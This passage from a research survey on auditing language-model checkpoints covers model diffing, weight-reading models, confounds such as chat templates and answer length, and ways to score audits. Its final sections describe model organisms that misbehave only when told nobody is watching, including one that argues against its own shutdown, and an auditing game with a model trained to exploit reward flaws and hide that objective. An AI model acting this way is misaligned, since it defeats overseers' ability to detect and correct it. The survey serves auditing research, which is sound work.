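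Some labels may reflect the chats more than the models. About half of OLMo's and Llama's labels and two-thirds of Qwen's contain the word "multilingual". The researchers attribute Qwen's higher share to its training on transfer between languages, but the high figures for all three may come from the mix of languages in the chat collection. The method returns the 20 largest directions per table for any pair, however trivial the difference, so labels from a model paired with its quantized copy would be a useful comparison.

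*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applied a related decomposition, which keeps only the largest terms, to the AuditBench models. The decomposition clearly beat earlier methods on models that had learned their hidden behavior from artificial documents, but did little better than the baseline on models trained with example conversations. The second result is more relevant here because public assistants learn mostly from example conversations.

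### Language models that read weights

An auditor can also ask another language model what the weight difference means, instead of labeling directions one by one. In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) train models to do this. They first make up to 100,000 small fine-tunes of one base model, each on a few documents, and save each as a LoRA, a compact add-on that holds only the change in the weights. They then train a reader model to answer questions about the documents from the add-on alone. The trained reader accepts add-ons that were not in its training data. According to its model card, one such reader never needs to run the fine-tuned model.

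LoRAcles have the best results so far on AuditBench, and they can describe some of what a model learned when training changed all of its weights, as ordinary post-training does. But De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that LoRAcles often invent findings and pick up only the most prominent changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) reports similar partial success on changes to all of the weights, with an add-on trained to make a fine-tuned model describe how it changed.

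A reader is also publicly available for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, so testers can try the method on fine-tunes of a fully open assistant. According to its model card, the reader gave practically the same response whichever fine-tune it received when run with the usual settings. Other testers should check for this fault by feeding their reader the weights of the wrong model, which should change its answer if it works.

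### How strong the evidence is on each pair

| Finding | Evidence | What an answer key would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment in Qwen3 8B, compared with Llama | Steering changes the behavior in Qwen but not in Llama; the feature appeared in all five runs, and a similar one in DeepSeek's Qwen3 model | A base model or earlier version to compare with |
| Copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B | Steering changes the behavior | The same |
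| Chat features in Gemma 2 2B | As a group, they move the base model's predictions toward the chat model's | The rate of each behavior in both checkpoints |
| Emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen uses more of them than two other assistants | The same prompts on Qwen's base model |
| Midjourney prompts in OLMo 7B | Matching examples in the training data | Any measured change in behavior |
| Less handling of hallucinations in Gemma 2 9B after SimPO | A smaller category of features | Error counts for both models |
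| Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B | Seven tokens at one position | Nearly everything |

The top two rows have the strongest evidence, but they cannot show what training changed because neither compares a model with the model it was trained from. Among the rows that do, Gemma 2 2B has the best evidence, although the test covered the features as a group and not the individual behaviors an auditor would report.

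A tester could do better by running these tools on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, where Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to confirm a change in behavior.

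## Controlling for confounds

Suppose a tool reports that DPO made OLMo 2 7B more willing to comply with harmful requests. The finding is correct, but the tool may have reached it by responding to a change in the length of the answers. If the auditor is a language model, its training data may have included Goodfire's account of the change. Neither would help in auditing an unfamiliar model, so a tester has to rule out such explanations before crediting the tool.

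### Several changes in one training run

Findings that always appear together, such as better math, tidier layout and closer adherence to instructions, are the usual sign that one training run combined several changes. Comparing adjacent training stages leaves fewer possible causes. A sibling model, trained from the same parent with only one of the changes, can separate the causes that remain.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) made siblings of this kind by training four base models only to follow instructions (*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*). Their post about the paper says about 500 examples were enough. The table shows the share of hard math problems that each version solved.

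| Base model | Before | After instruction-following training only | Average of public instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 28% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13% | 12% | 17% |

Learning to follow instructions accounts for about half of Qwen2.5 7B's ten-point gain, but none of Llama 3 8B's gain. An auditor who reported that post-training had taught Qwen2.5 7B mathematics would be overstating the case.

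Siblings can still differ in how much training they received, and it may be impossible to match every quantity at once. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English plus another language with models trained on English alone. If both are trained on the same amount of English, the bilingual model gets more training in total. The paper therefore matches the amount of English in one comparison and the total amount of training in another. In both, the bilingual and English-only models differed more than English-only models trained from different random seeds differed from each other, so neither quantity alone explains the difference.

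### Selection in what developers release and document

Testers can use only pairs that somebody chose to publish. Qwen2.5 models and their descendants made up 796 of the 4,576 models on the public leaderboard that Jin and colleagues studied. The researchers suspect that people favor Qwen models because post-training improves them a lot and the improvement is easy to see. A tool tested mostly on such pairs will look better than it would on pairs whose models differ less.

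Documentation is selective too. An answer key based on developers' announcements rewards a tool for finding improvements more than for finding harms.

To limit both problems, the tester can write down a rule for choosing pairs before looking at them, such as "every base-and-assistant pair with 7 to 9 billion parameters released this year". The tester can also report each family's results separately and measure some behaviors that no developer mentions.

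### Chat templates that break a base model

A chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking and where the turn ends. Assistants learn these markers in post-training, but a base model's training data may not have included them. If the base model responds to the template with nonsense, almost any ability the assistant has will look like something post-training added.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a prompt template can change a base model's score. On five math tests, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. A tester who used DeepSeek's template before and after training would credit the training with all of the model's mathematical ability. Liu and colleagues point out that a mismatched template can destroy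 a base model's ability to reason, so that reinforcement learning then appears to create it.

No single rule about chat templates works for every base model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 8B already uses its chat template correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B did not follow one until the researchers also trained its output layer. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the chat template lowered math accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a lot.

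Templates can also change the size of a difference without creating it. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) measured how reliably Qwen2.5 0.5B and its instruction-tuned version answer in the right language. When the question was in one language and the answer had to be in another, the scores were:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 29.4% | 38.8% | 9.3 points |
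| With a template | 44.7% | 63.0% | 18.3 points |

The apparent effect of post-training nearly doubles, although the weights are the same in both rows.

One remedy is to use the same plain format for both checkpoints. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found that Gemma 2's official template often broke the base model, so it labeled the turns "User" and "Assistant" instead. It suggests that this could hide features that respond mainly to the official markers.

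It is safer to run both formats. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models, measuring how closely each model's preferences matched a reference ordering. The instruction-tuned model scored higher than its base at every size in both formats, but two of the instruction-tuned models showed much larger preference margins with the chat template. A tester with similar results could put the direction of the change in the answer key, but should state the format when giving its size.

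Before choosing a format, the tester should check whether the base model answers questions. Liu and colleagues gave each base model 500 math problems and had GPT-4o mini judge whether it answered or just continued the text. Qwen2.5 models answered every problem when given no template, while Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with one.

### Length, fluency and general ability

Reinforcement learning can lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to the behavior a tester cares about. Liu and colleagues found one cause in GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length. If a 100-token wrong answer and a 1,000-token wrong answer both earn a penalty of 1, each token of the first gets a penalty of 0.01 and each token of the second gets 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

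GRPO's division by length may explain why such answers grow longer, which people have often taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was made, already wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with a second source of bias, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and math performance held up. An auditor who reported "learned to reflect" for a GRPO-trained model might only have noticed that its answers got longer.

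The tester can check whether answer length explains a finding by pairing answers of similar length, or cutting both to the same number of tokens, and running the tool again. If the finding disappears, it may have been about length, or it may have been real and lost in the cutting, which could remove a warning that the model puts at the end. The results from both runs are therefore worth reporting.

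Tools that read activations have a similar problem. Minder and colleagues noticed that Gemma 2 2B's activations were larger overall after chat training, which made shared features look somewhat more characteristic of the chat model. Scaling both models' activations to the same average size before comparing them would reduce this effect.

General ability is hard to separate from preparation for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 base models. Models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, by 7 points on a test of exam knowledge and 19 on school math. The researchers suspected that the newer models' pretraining data had included similar tasks, for example in instruction data. When they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same examples of such tasks,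 both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also produced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning some copies of the older models on the practice material. Those copies scored 9 and 22 points higher than the originals, and giving every model the same further training erased the lead. The newer models' advantage apparently came from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more. They led by 11 to 12 points when the questions listed the options and asked for a letter, but had no advantage on the same questions when the researchers scored the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer.

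The adjustment works less well when the practice material doesn't match the test. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the gap fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points after practice on questions that mostly had four options. When six wrong options were removed from each MMLU-Pro question, leaving four, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for complete agreement, around 0 for unrelated rankings), rose from 0.52 to 0.76 once every model had trained for each test. On one question-answering test, Gemma 2 9B originally ranked first and its instruction-tuned version 17th. After both received the same training for the test, they ranked first and second.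 An auditor who inferred from the original scores that instruction tuning had erased a lot of knowledge would probably have been wrong.

A tester can use this method to check claims that one checkpoint has more knowledge or better reasoning. It is a poor way to prepare models for the audit itself, because even neutral fine-tuning can change refusals and honesty, as Casademunt and colleagues found with the censored Qwen models.

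### Serving software and sampling settings

Small undocumented choices about prompts and sampling can change a model's accuracy by up to 70% and reverse rankings, according to BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, a leaderboard that deliberately varies these choices. Some settings matter less. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), math results were similar at temperatures of 1 and 0.6 (a lower temperature makes token choice less random), but changing the template significantly altered a base model's scores.

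The two models in a checkpoint pair can run under different settings without anyone noticing. Some releases come with recommended sampling settings that a program applies automatically, and these can differ between a base model and its assistant. Software bugs can also affect only one copy, as happened with the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B.

The tester should run both checkpoints in the same version of the same program, at the same precision, and set the temperature and maximum length explicitly. It also helps to save the exact text the program sends to each model, because template errors show up there. Two sets of answers from the same checkpoint can serve as a null pair for the tool.

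### An auditor that recognizes the models

A language model that audits a well-known pair may have been trained on the pair's model card, technical report and complaints about it. The usual sign of this is a correct finding that the transcript doesn't support. For example, an auditor might report that a model had preference training on safety data after asking it only about cooking.

The tester should hide the models' names from the auditor and also remove them from the models' answers, because a model may say who made it. If the answer key has an entry about a model's stated identity, the tester should remove that entry too.

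A model's style can reveal its family even when the names are removed. PhyloLM infers how models are related from only the first four characters of each continuation, by comparing how often different models produce the same ones (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). *LLM DNA* (2025) predicts relationships more accurately than PhyloLM, even among models that share a tokenizer. These results show that outputs contain information about a model's family, though an auditor chatting with the model may not identify it as well as these specialized programs, which compare many samples.

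The tester has to measure how much the auditor already knows. The simplest way is to tell an auditor only the type of pair, such as "a base model and its instruction-tuned version", and have it guess what changed. It will probably guess that the later model refuses more, uses more formatting and follows instructions better, and most of that will be right. If an auditor with a tool does no better, the tool has added nothing on that pair.

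### The controls as a protocol

1. Write down the rule for choosing pairs. Prefer adjacent training stages, and look for a sibling trained from the same parent.
2. Check that the base model answers questions in the chosen format, then give both checkpoints the same prompts in a plain format and in the official one.
3. Fix the software, precision and sampling settings, and run the tool on one checkpoint against itself.
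4. Hide the models' names and decide at random which one to call A in each run.
5. Run the four auditors below, giving the same number of prompts to each one that can question the models.
6. Repeat the audit with answers of matched length.
7. At the end of each run, ask the auditor to name the models. Report the runs in which it succeeded separately.

| Auditor | Told the type of pair | Can question both models | Results from the tool |
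|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | Yes | Yes | From this pair |
| Without the tool | Yes | Yes | None |
| Guessing only | Yes | No | None |
| With the wrong results | Yes | Yes | From another pair of the same type |

The gap between the first two auditors is the best estimate of what the tool contributes. The gap between the second and third shows what the auditor learned by questioning the models. Comparing the fourth with the first tests whether the content of the tool's results matters. If the fourth auditor does as well as the first, the results may only be prompting the auditor to think harder or make more guesses.

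### Comparing the changes in two families

Sometimes no sibling exists and the tester has to use another family for comparison. Suppose that two developers ran similar DPO stages, but only the developer of family B included a new safety dataset. The tester wants to know whether the dataset made B refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rates in this example are invented:

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
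|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, without the dataset | 4% | 9% | +5 points |
| Family B, with the dataset | 6% | 19% | +13 points |

The difference-in-differences is the change in B minus the change in A:

(19 − 6) − (9 − 4) = 8 points

B's 13-point change overestimates the dataset's effect because it includes whatever DPO does to refusals without the dataset. The 10-point gap between the two finished models is also too high, because B already refused 2 points more often at the start. Subtracting those 2 points gives an estimate of 8. If the tester measured each of the four rates on a separate random sample of 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points either way, for a range of 3 to 13.

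The tester has to test the difference between A's change and B's directly. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticizes an earlier study for running separate tests and comparing which results were significant. Suppose B rose by 6 points and A by 4, each with a margin of error of 5. B's rise would be significant and A's would not, but the 2-point difference between them would be well within its own margin of about 7.

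*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) applies the method to real models. It compares standard models with looped ones, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and measures how much each type's grammar worsens when training includes images. Adding images also meant changing the training text. If the new text affects both types equally, its effect cancels out, but any difference between its effects on the two types remains in the result.

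The calculation is valid only if A and B would have changed by the same amount without the dataset. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) compares a model's performance on text it has trained on with its performance on text it hasn't. The paper assumes that performance on both would have changed equally across checkpoints if the model had trained on neither.

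The assumption fails in the table from Jin and colleagues. Their instruction-following training raised Qwen2.5 7B's math score by 5 points and left Llama 3 8B's unchanged. If Qwen's developer had also added a math dataset that had no effect, the difference-in-differences would be 5 − 0 = 5 points, and the tester would wrongly attribute all 5 points to that dataset.

Using several comparison families helps expose this problem. The same training changed the four models' math scores by between −1 and +5 points, so a 5-point gap between two families' score changes is weak evidence that their training differed. If both families have intermediate checkpoints, the tester can also check whether they changed similarly in earlier stages. A sibling is a better comparison because it starts from the same parent, so the "before" scores are identical and the tester only has to compare the two finished models.

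### The base model as a common cause

A shared base model can also create misleading patterns across a large collection of pairs. Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a common cause of all its fine-tuned versions' abilities. A strong base makes these versions better at both reasoning and following instructions, so the two abilities will be correlated across a leaderboard even if neither affects the other. Similarly, a tool that happens to work well on Qwen models may appear to specialize in detecting math training just because Qwen models improved most at math.

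The remedy is to compare models that share a base. This requires tracing each model to its original base, because the leaderboard's "base model" column usually names another fine-tuned model. Jin and colleagues did this for 3,360 of the 4,576 models. Scores on six benchmarks varied together in much the same way among the descendants of five of the eight most common bases. The descendants of the other three, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, followed different patterns.

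For four of the bases, the scores fit a causal chain in which general ability affects instruction following, and instruction following affects math. The post about the work reports that adding two more bases changed what the first factor measured, but the link from instruction following to math held. In a direct test of that link, instruction training improved math in both Qwen models but not in Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 9B. The post nevertheless counts Llama 3 8B among the models that improved. This causal chain is less well supported than the need to control for the base.

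Shared ancestry also affects the margin of error, because related pairs are not independent cases. Ritch allowed for this by resampling whole lineages instead of individual comparisons, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues grouped their models by family when calculating statistical significance. A tester with many pairs but few bases should also account for shared ancestry.

### Confounds that no control removes

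When a developer combined several changes in one private training run, outsiders can train their own sibling model, but they can only approximate the original training recipe. Even with open data, two behaviors may come from the same examples. For instance, an example of a polite refusal teaches both refusal and politeness, so removing it from the data removes training for both.

Matching pairs more carefully doesn't fully remove confounds. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of models trained on DNA, matched pairs on everything it could control and still listed differences in size, training length and the exact data. Language models from different families have the same problem.

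A base model and an assistant have learned different formats, so any shared prompt will suit one better than the other. Public pairs also can't represent the checkpoints that developers decided not to release, which may include those whose training went wrong.

Testers also cannot remove the auditor's general knowledge of what assistants are usually like. They can prevent the auditor from recalling a model card by using an obscure pair, or one released after the auditor's training ended, but on a typical pair general knowledge alone will still produce some correct answers.

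## Scoring an audit when the list of true differences is incomplete

The tester compares each auditor's findings with the answer key. The key for a public pair is never complete, so a finding that isn't on it may be false or may be a true difference that nobody has documented. How the tester scores these findings can decide whether a tool looks good or bad.

In an invented example, a tester has frozen an answer key of ten differences between two checkpoints. An auditor using a tool reports 20 differences, of which six match the key and 14 don't.

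### Recall and precision

Suppose an auditor reports 20 findings, which include 6 of the 10 documented differences. Recall is the share of true differences that the auditor found. The tester can calculate it only for the documented differences, where it is 6/10, or 60%. Precision is the share of findings that are true. It is 6/20, or 30%, if the other 14 findings are all false, and 100% if they are all true.

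Some evaluations use the lower figure. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted errors in texts and had language models review them. If a model correctly reported an error that was already in the original text, the study counted it as a false positive. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, doesn't report precision, on the grounds that counting every unlisted comment as false would be misleading. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) explains that treating unlabeled cases as negative makes a classifier look worse than it is.

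Answer keys for code review can also miss many issues. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested review tools on 50 proposed software changes, for which experts had listed 136 issues. The list lacked 41 groups of concerns that at least three tools had flagged. Each time people reviewed the same 50 changes again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign of running out. A tester who tries to complete the key before scoring an audit will probably also keep finding missed differences.

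### Matching findings to the key

Deciding whether a finding matches an entry takes judgment, and a judge who wants the tool to succeed will be generous. The tester should therefore shuffle the findings from all auditors into one list and remove anything that shows which auditor reported each one.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) uses a suitably strict matching rule. Two people judge each match and can accept it only by quoting a passage from the AI's review that raises the same concern in the same direction, in any wording. Applied to an audit, this rule means that "refuses more" doesn't match "refuses less", and "the tone changed" doesn't match "became more formal".

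Each entry on the list should count only once. Otherwise an auditor who reports more headings, more bullet points and more bold text could get credit three times for a single entry about formatting. False findings should also lower the score. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent make ten guesses and counted the run as a success if any was right, so an agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones scored as well as an agent with no wrong guesses.

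### Testing findings on fresh prompts

The tester next runs both checkpoints on prompts the auditor hasn't used. A judge who can't see which model wrote which answer then looks for each reported behavior. Suppose eight of the 14 unlisted findings pass this retest. With the six matches, that makes 14 of 20, so precision is now at least 70% if the retest is right.

It is better to retest all 20 findings than only the unlisted ones. Search engine evaluation has a similar problem, because nobody can judge every document. Evaluators usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant, which can bias the results, as Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin point out in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (2024). *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) tried having language models judge only the unjudged documents. This favored or penalized new search systems,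 depending on which model did the judging, and the effect grew with the number of unjudged documents. Having the model judge every document worked better because the same biases then applied to every system. For the same reason, the findings of the auditor without the tool should get the same retest.

The six findings that failed may still be true. They may have failed because of the choice of prompts. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with the version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and opinions, but about ten of 50 passed on prompts to finish sentences from Wikipedia.

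The settings used to run the models can also hide a difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. With step-by-step reasoning off, the model trained mostly on harmful advice turned down chances to expand its own resources or influence less often, by 30 percentage points. With reasoning on, the gap was about one point, too small to distinguish from noise.

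The retest may also be too small to confirm a true difference. Pope and colleagues calculate that, under a strict correction for testing 135 hypotheses, a retest with 80 scored answers can confirm a difference only if its AUC is at least 0.72 (guessing gives 0.5). With 400 answers, an AUC of 0.60 is enough.

The six findings are therefore best labeled "unconfirmed". *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) similarly separates plausible but unlisted code-review comments from confirmed and fabricated ones.

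Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) show in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that incomplete labels can be used to estimate the total number of true cases if the known cases are a random sample of them. In the example, the 14 true findings would then be about 60% of a total of about 23 differences. But documented differences are not a random sample, since developers mostly report improvements and testers look for the differences they expect. If the undocumented differences are harder to find, the total is larger and the tool's recall is below 60%.

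### Scoring the tool on null pairs

Suppose the tester also runs the tool on a null pair, which is two sets of answers from the same checkpoint. The tool reports 15 differences, nearly as many as on the real pair, so the raw count is little help in detecting real differences. The number that pass the retest is much more informative, because only one passes on the null pair, compared with 14 on the real pair. If all 14 unlisted findings on the real pair were false, only about one of them should have passed (14 × 1/15), so luck is a poor explanation for the eight that did.

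The retest needs the same check. Kaplan sampled each of 40 combinations of model and settings twice and compared the two samples on three sets of questions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases on the first set, one on the second and none on the third. Chance alone would produce about two per set. On the questions about self-interest, two samples from the same model typically differed by about three points, so a single reported shift of that size could easily be noise.

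The tester can also make a null pair from the real answers. *Measured or Real?* (2026) randomly reassigns the models' scores on each test question, which makes the models equal, so any significant difference must be false. In 200 shuffles of each of four benchmarks, 5% to 7% of the shuffles produced at least one false difference, close to the intended 5%. In an audit, the tester would swap the two checkpoints' answers on a random half of the prompts and run the tool on the mixed sets.

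Null pairs probably underestimate the number of false findings on a real pair. A wrong description can pass the retest because it is related to a true one, as the near misses did in the persona test by Pope and colleagues. For instance, if answers became shorter, a judge may also rate them as less friendly. A null pair has no real change, so a wrong description can't pass this way.

### Subtracting what an auditor finds without the tool

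Suppose the auditor without the tool finds five of the ten documented differences. The auditor with the tool found six, so the tool's gain is one difference, or ten percentage points of recall. The auditor without the tool may also have reported some of the eight confirmed but unlisted differences, so the tester can't credit all eight to the tool.

The comparison should also show which differences each auditor found, because a tester who sees only the totals might discard a tool that is useful for one kind of behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent transcripts from Petri, a program that automatically probes a model in long conversations, and the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the transcripts, the agent identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. It identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare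 in 37 runs, down from 60.

### Reporting severity

A gain of one difference could be a serious safety problem or a change in punctuation. The tester should give every entry a severity when freezing the key, and then report the results by severity. In the example, they might look like this:

| Severity | In the key | Found with the tool | Found without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 0 | 1 |
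| Medium | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The tool wins on the total, but most people would prefer the auditor without it, which found one of the two serious changes.

After the audit, someone has to rate the findings that aren't on the list of true differences, and a language model can do this only roughly. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in a sample of 60 papers. The model rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive and the people rated 86 as substantive, but only 62 mistakes were in both groups. A person should therefore check at least the findings that might be serious.

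Frequency belongs in a separate column, so that dangerous advice doesn't rank low just because it is rare.

### Why rare behaviors escape

Suppose that one of the two high-severity behaviors occurs in 0.1% of the later checkpoint's answers. The chance that it appears at least once in 500 answers is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

so an auditor who reads 500 answers will more likely than not never see it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 answers. And if a behavior doesn't appear in 500 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

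Seeing the behavior once also doesn't show that the checkpoints differ. Suppose the tester samples equally many answers from both and the behavior appears *k* times, always in the later checkpoint. If the checkpoints were the same, the probability that all *k* appearances would come from one of them is 2 × (1/2)*ᵏ*. This first falls below 5% at *k* = 6, where it is about 3%. If the later checkpoint shows the behavior in 0.1% of its answers, the tester needs about 6,000 answers from each checkpoint, on average, to see it six times.

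Plain sampling is therefore a poor way to confirm rare behaviors. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for estimating how often such behaviors occur. For example, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely individual prompts are to produce a behavior and forecasts from the highest of these probabilities. A tester without such a method should report recall separately for entries too rare to appear in the answers the auditor saw.

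### Errors of language-model judges

A language model judge usually does the matching and the retesting. In the code-review study by Zhang and colleagues, experts repeated 125 of the judge's matching decisions and agreed with 85.6% of them. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.71. Kumar reports a κ of 0.75 for a judge in a similar task, and 0.616 in a check with a second judge. A judge that disagrees with experts on one decision in seven will get about three of the 20 matches in the example wrong, which is more than the tool's entire gain of one.

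Judges are also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same questions in two different wordings, and repeated one wording unchanged to measure how consistent each judge's answers were. Rating a summary from 1 to 5 was the least stable task, where rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 points beyond the judges' own inconsistency, compared with 3 to 6 points for tasks with two possible answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge gave the same rating every time when the wording was repeated, but only 67% of the time when it changed. So it is safer to ask yes-or-no questions and to try more than one wording.

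Adding more judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, for each of which 100 people had also given a label. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The panel did barely better than its best member, and on two other datasets it did worse.

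The tester can correct for a judge's errors after measuring them on findings that people have checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of true findings that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of false ones that it rejects. Suppose these are 90% and 70%. The judge accepted eight of the 14 unlisted findings, or 57%, so the corrected share is (0.57 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or about 45%. This lowers the number of true unlisted findings from eight to about six, and precision from 70% to about 62%. With only 14 findings, the estimate could easily be off by two or three, so the correction is more useful for results pooled over many pairs.

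The correction is valid only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new material. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rates can depend on what the judge reads, so a tester can't assume that they carry over from one agent to another. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, but this is true only if the biases stay the same, and a change in length or style could alter them. Even a small remaining bias can point to the wrong winner in a near-tie, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), and a gain of one difference out of ten is a near-tie.

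### Counting model families instead of prompts

Many evaluations treat related observations as independent, which makes their results look too certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation allows for related observations, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but counted the six answers as one observation because they were correlated.

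The choice of judge and its instructions also add uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. Adding data made the problem worse, because the reported margin of error kept shrinking while this uncertainty remained.

For a claim about a tool in general, the independent unit is the model family, not the prompt, because a tool that suits one model will probably suit its relatives. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim because all three judges behind it came from one vendor. In the new study, they grouped judges by vendor when calculating uncertainty. Only two of the four effects clearly exceeded the size they had set as meaningful, whereas all four would have without the grouping.

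Suppose a tool's gain varies between families with a standard deviation of 10 points, and testing each pair on 500 prompts estimates its gain with a standard error of 5 points. With one pair from each of three families, the standard error of the average gain is √((10² + 5²)/3), or 6.5 points. Using four times as many prompts lowers it only to 6.0, while using six families with the original 500 prompts per pair lowers it to 4.6.

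A sign test is a simple way to compare two tools across families. If neither tool were better, each would be equally likely to win on any pair, and the probability that the same tool would win on all of six independent pairs would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. With five pairs it would be 0.06, so the tester needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% level. If the better tool loses once, the tester needs nine pairs in total.

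Six pairs from one family would not be enough. Kohli's formula also applies to them, and if their results had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 1.7 independent pairs. Results from pairs with different base models may not be fully independent either. For instance, a tool that does well on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 may be responding to the training examples they share.

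## Deciding between public pairs and model organisms

Six independent public pairs with good answer keys are hard to assemble, so many researchers train their own test models, called model organisms. They know what they planted, can train the model to hide it, and can produce as many versions as their budget allows. But they don't know whether a tool that does well on a model organism would also do well on an ordinary model. Several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that results carry over, though they disagree about whether model organisms make tools look better or worse than they are.

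### What organisms make possible

Kane and colleagues trained five model organisms from Qwen3 8B. Each one misbehaves only when its system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, indicates that nobody will review its answers. One then stops warning users about obvious dangers, and another argues against its own shutdown. Each organism has a control trained on the same user messages but always with well-behaved answers. If a tool gives different results for the two, the planted behavior is the most likely explanation. Public pairs rarely allow such a clean comparison. Each training run also took little compute, about two hours on a single processor.

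Model organisms also let testers study concealment. Kane and colleagues tried ten known techniques for getting a model to reveal hidden behavior, such as writing the first words of its answer for it. The organisms showed the behavior about as often as the controls did, so none of the techniques could be used to distinguish them. The public models most similar to these organisms are the censored Chinese ones.

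### Auditing games with human players

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and then to conceal this objective, and three of the four auditing teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Szablewski and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective, but it provided little evidence about false alarms because the teams didn't also have to recognize models with nothing hidden in them.

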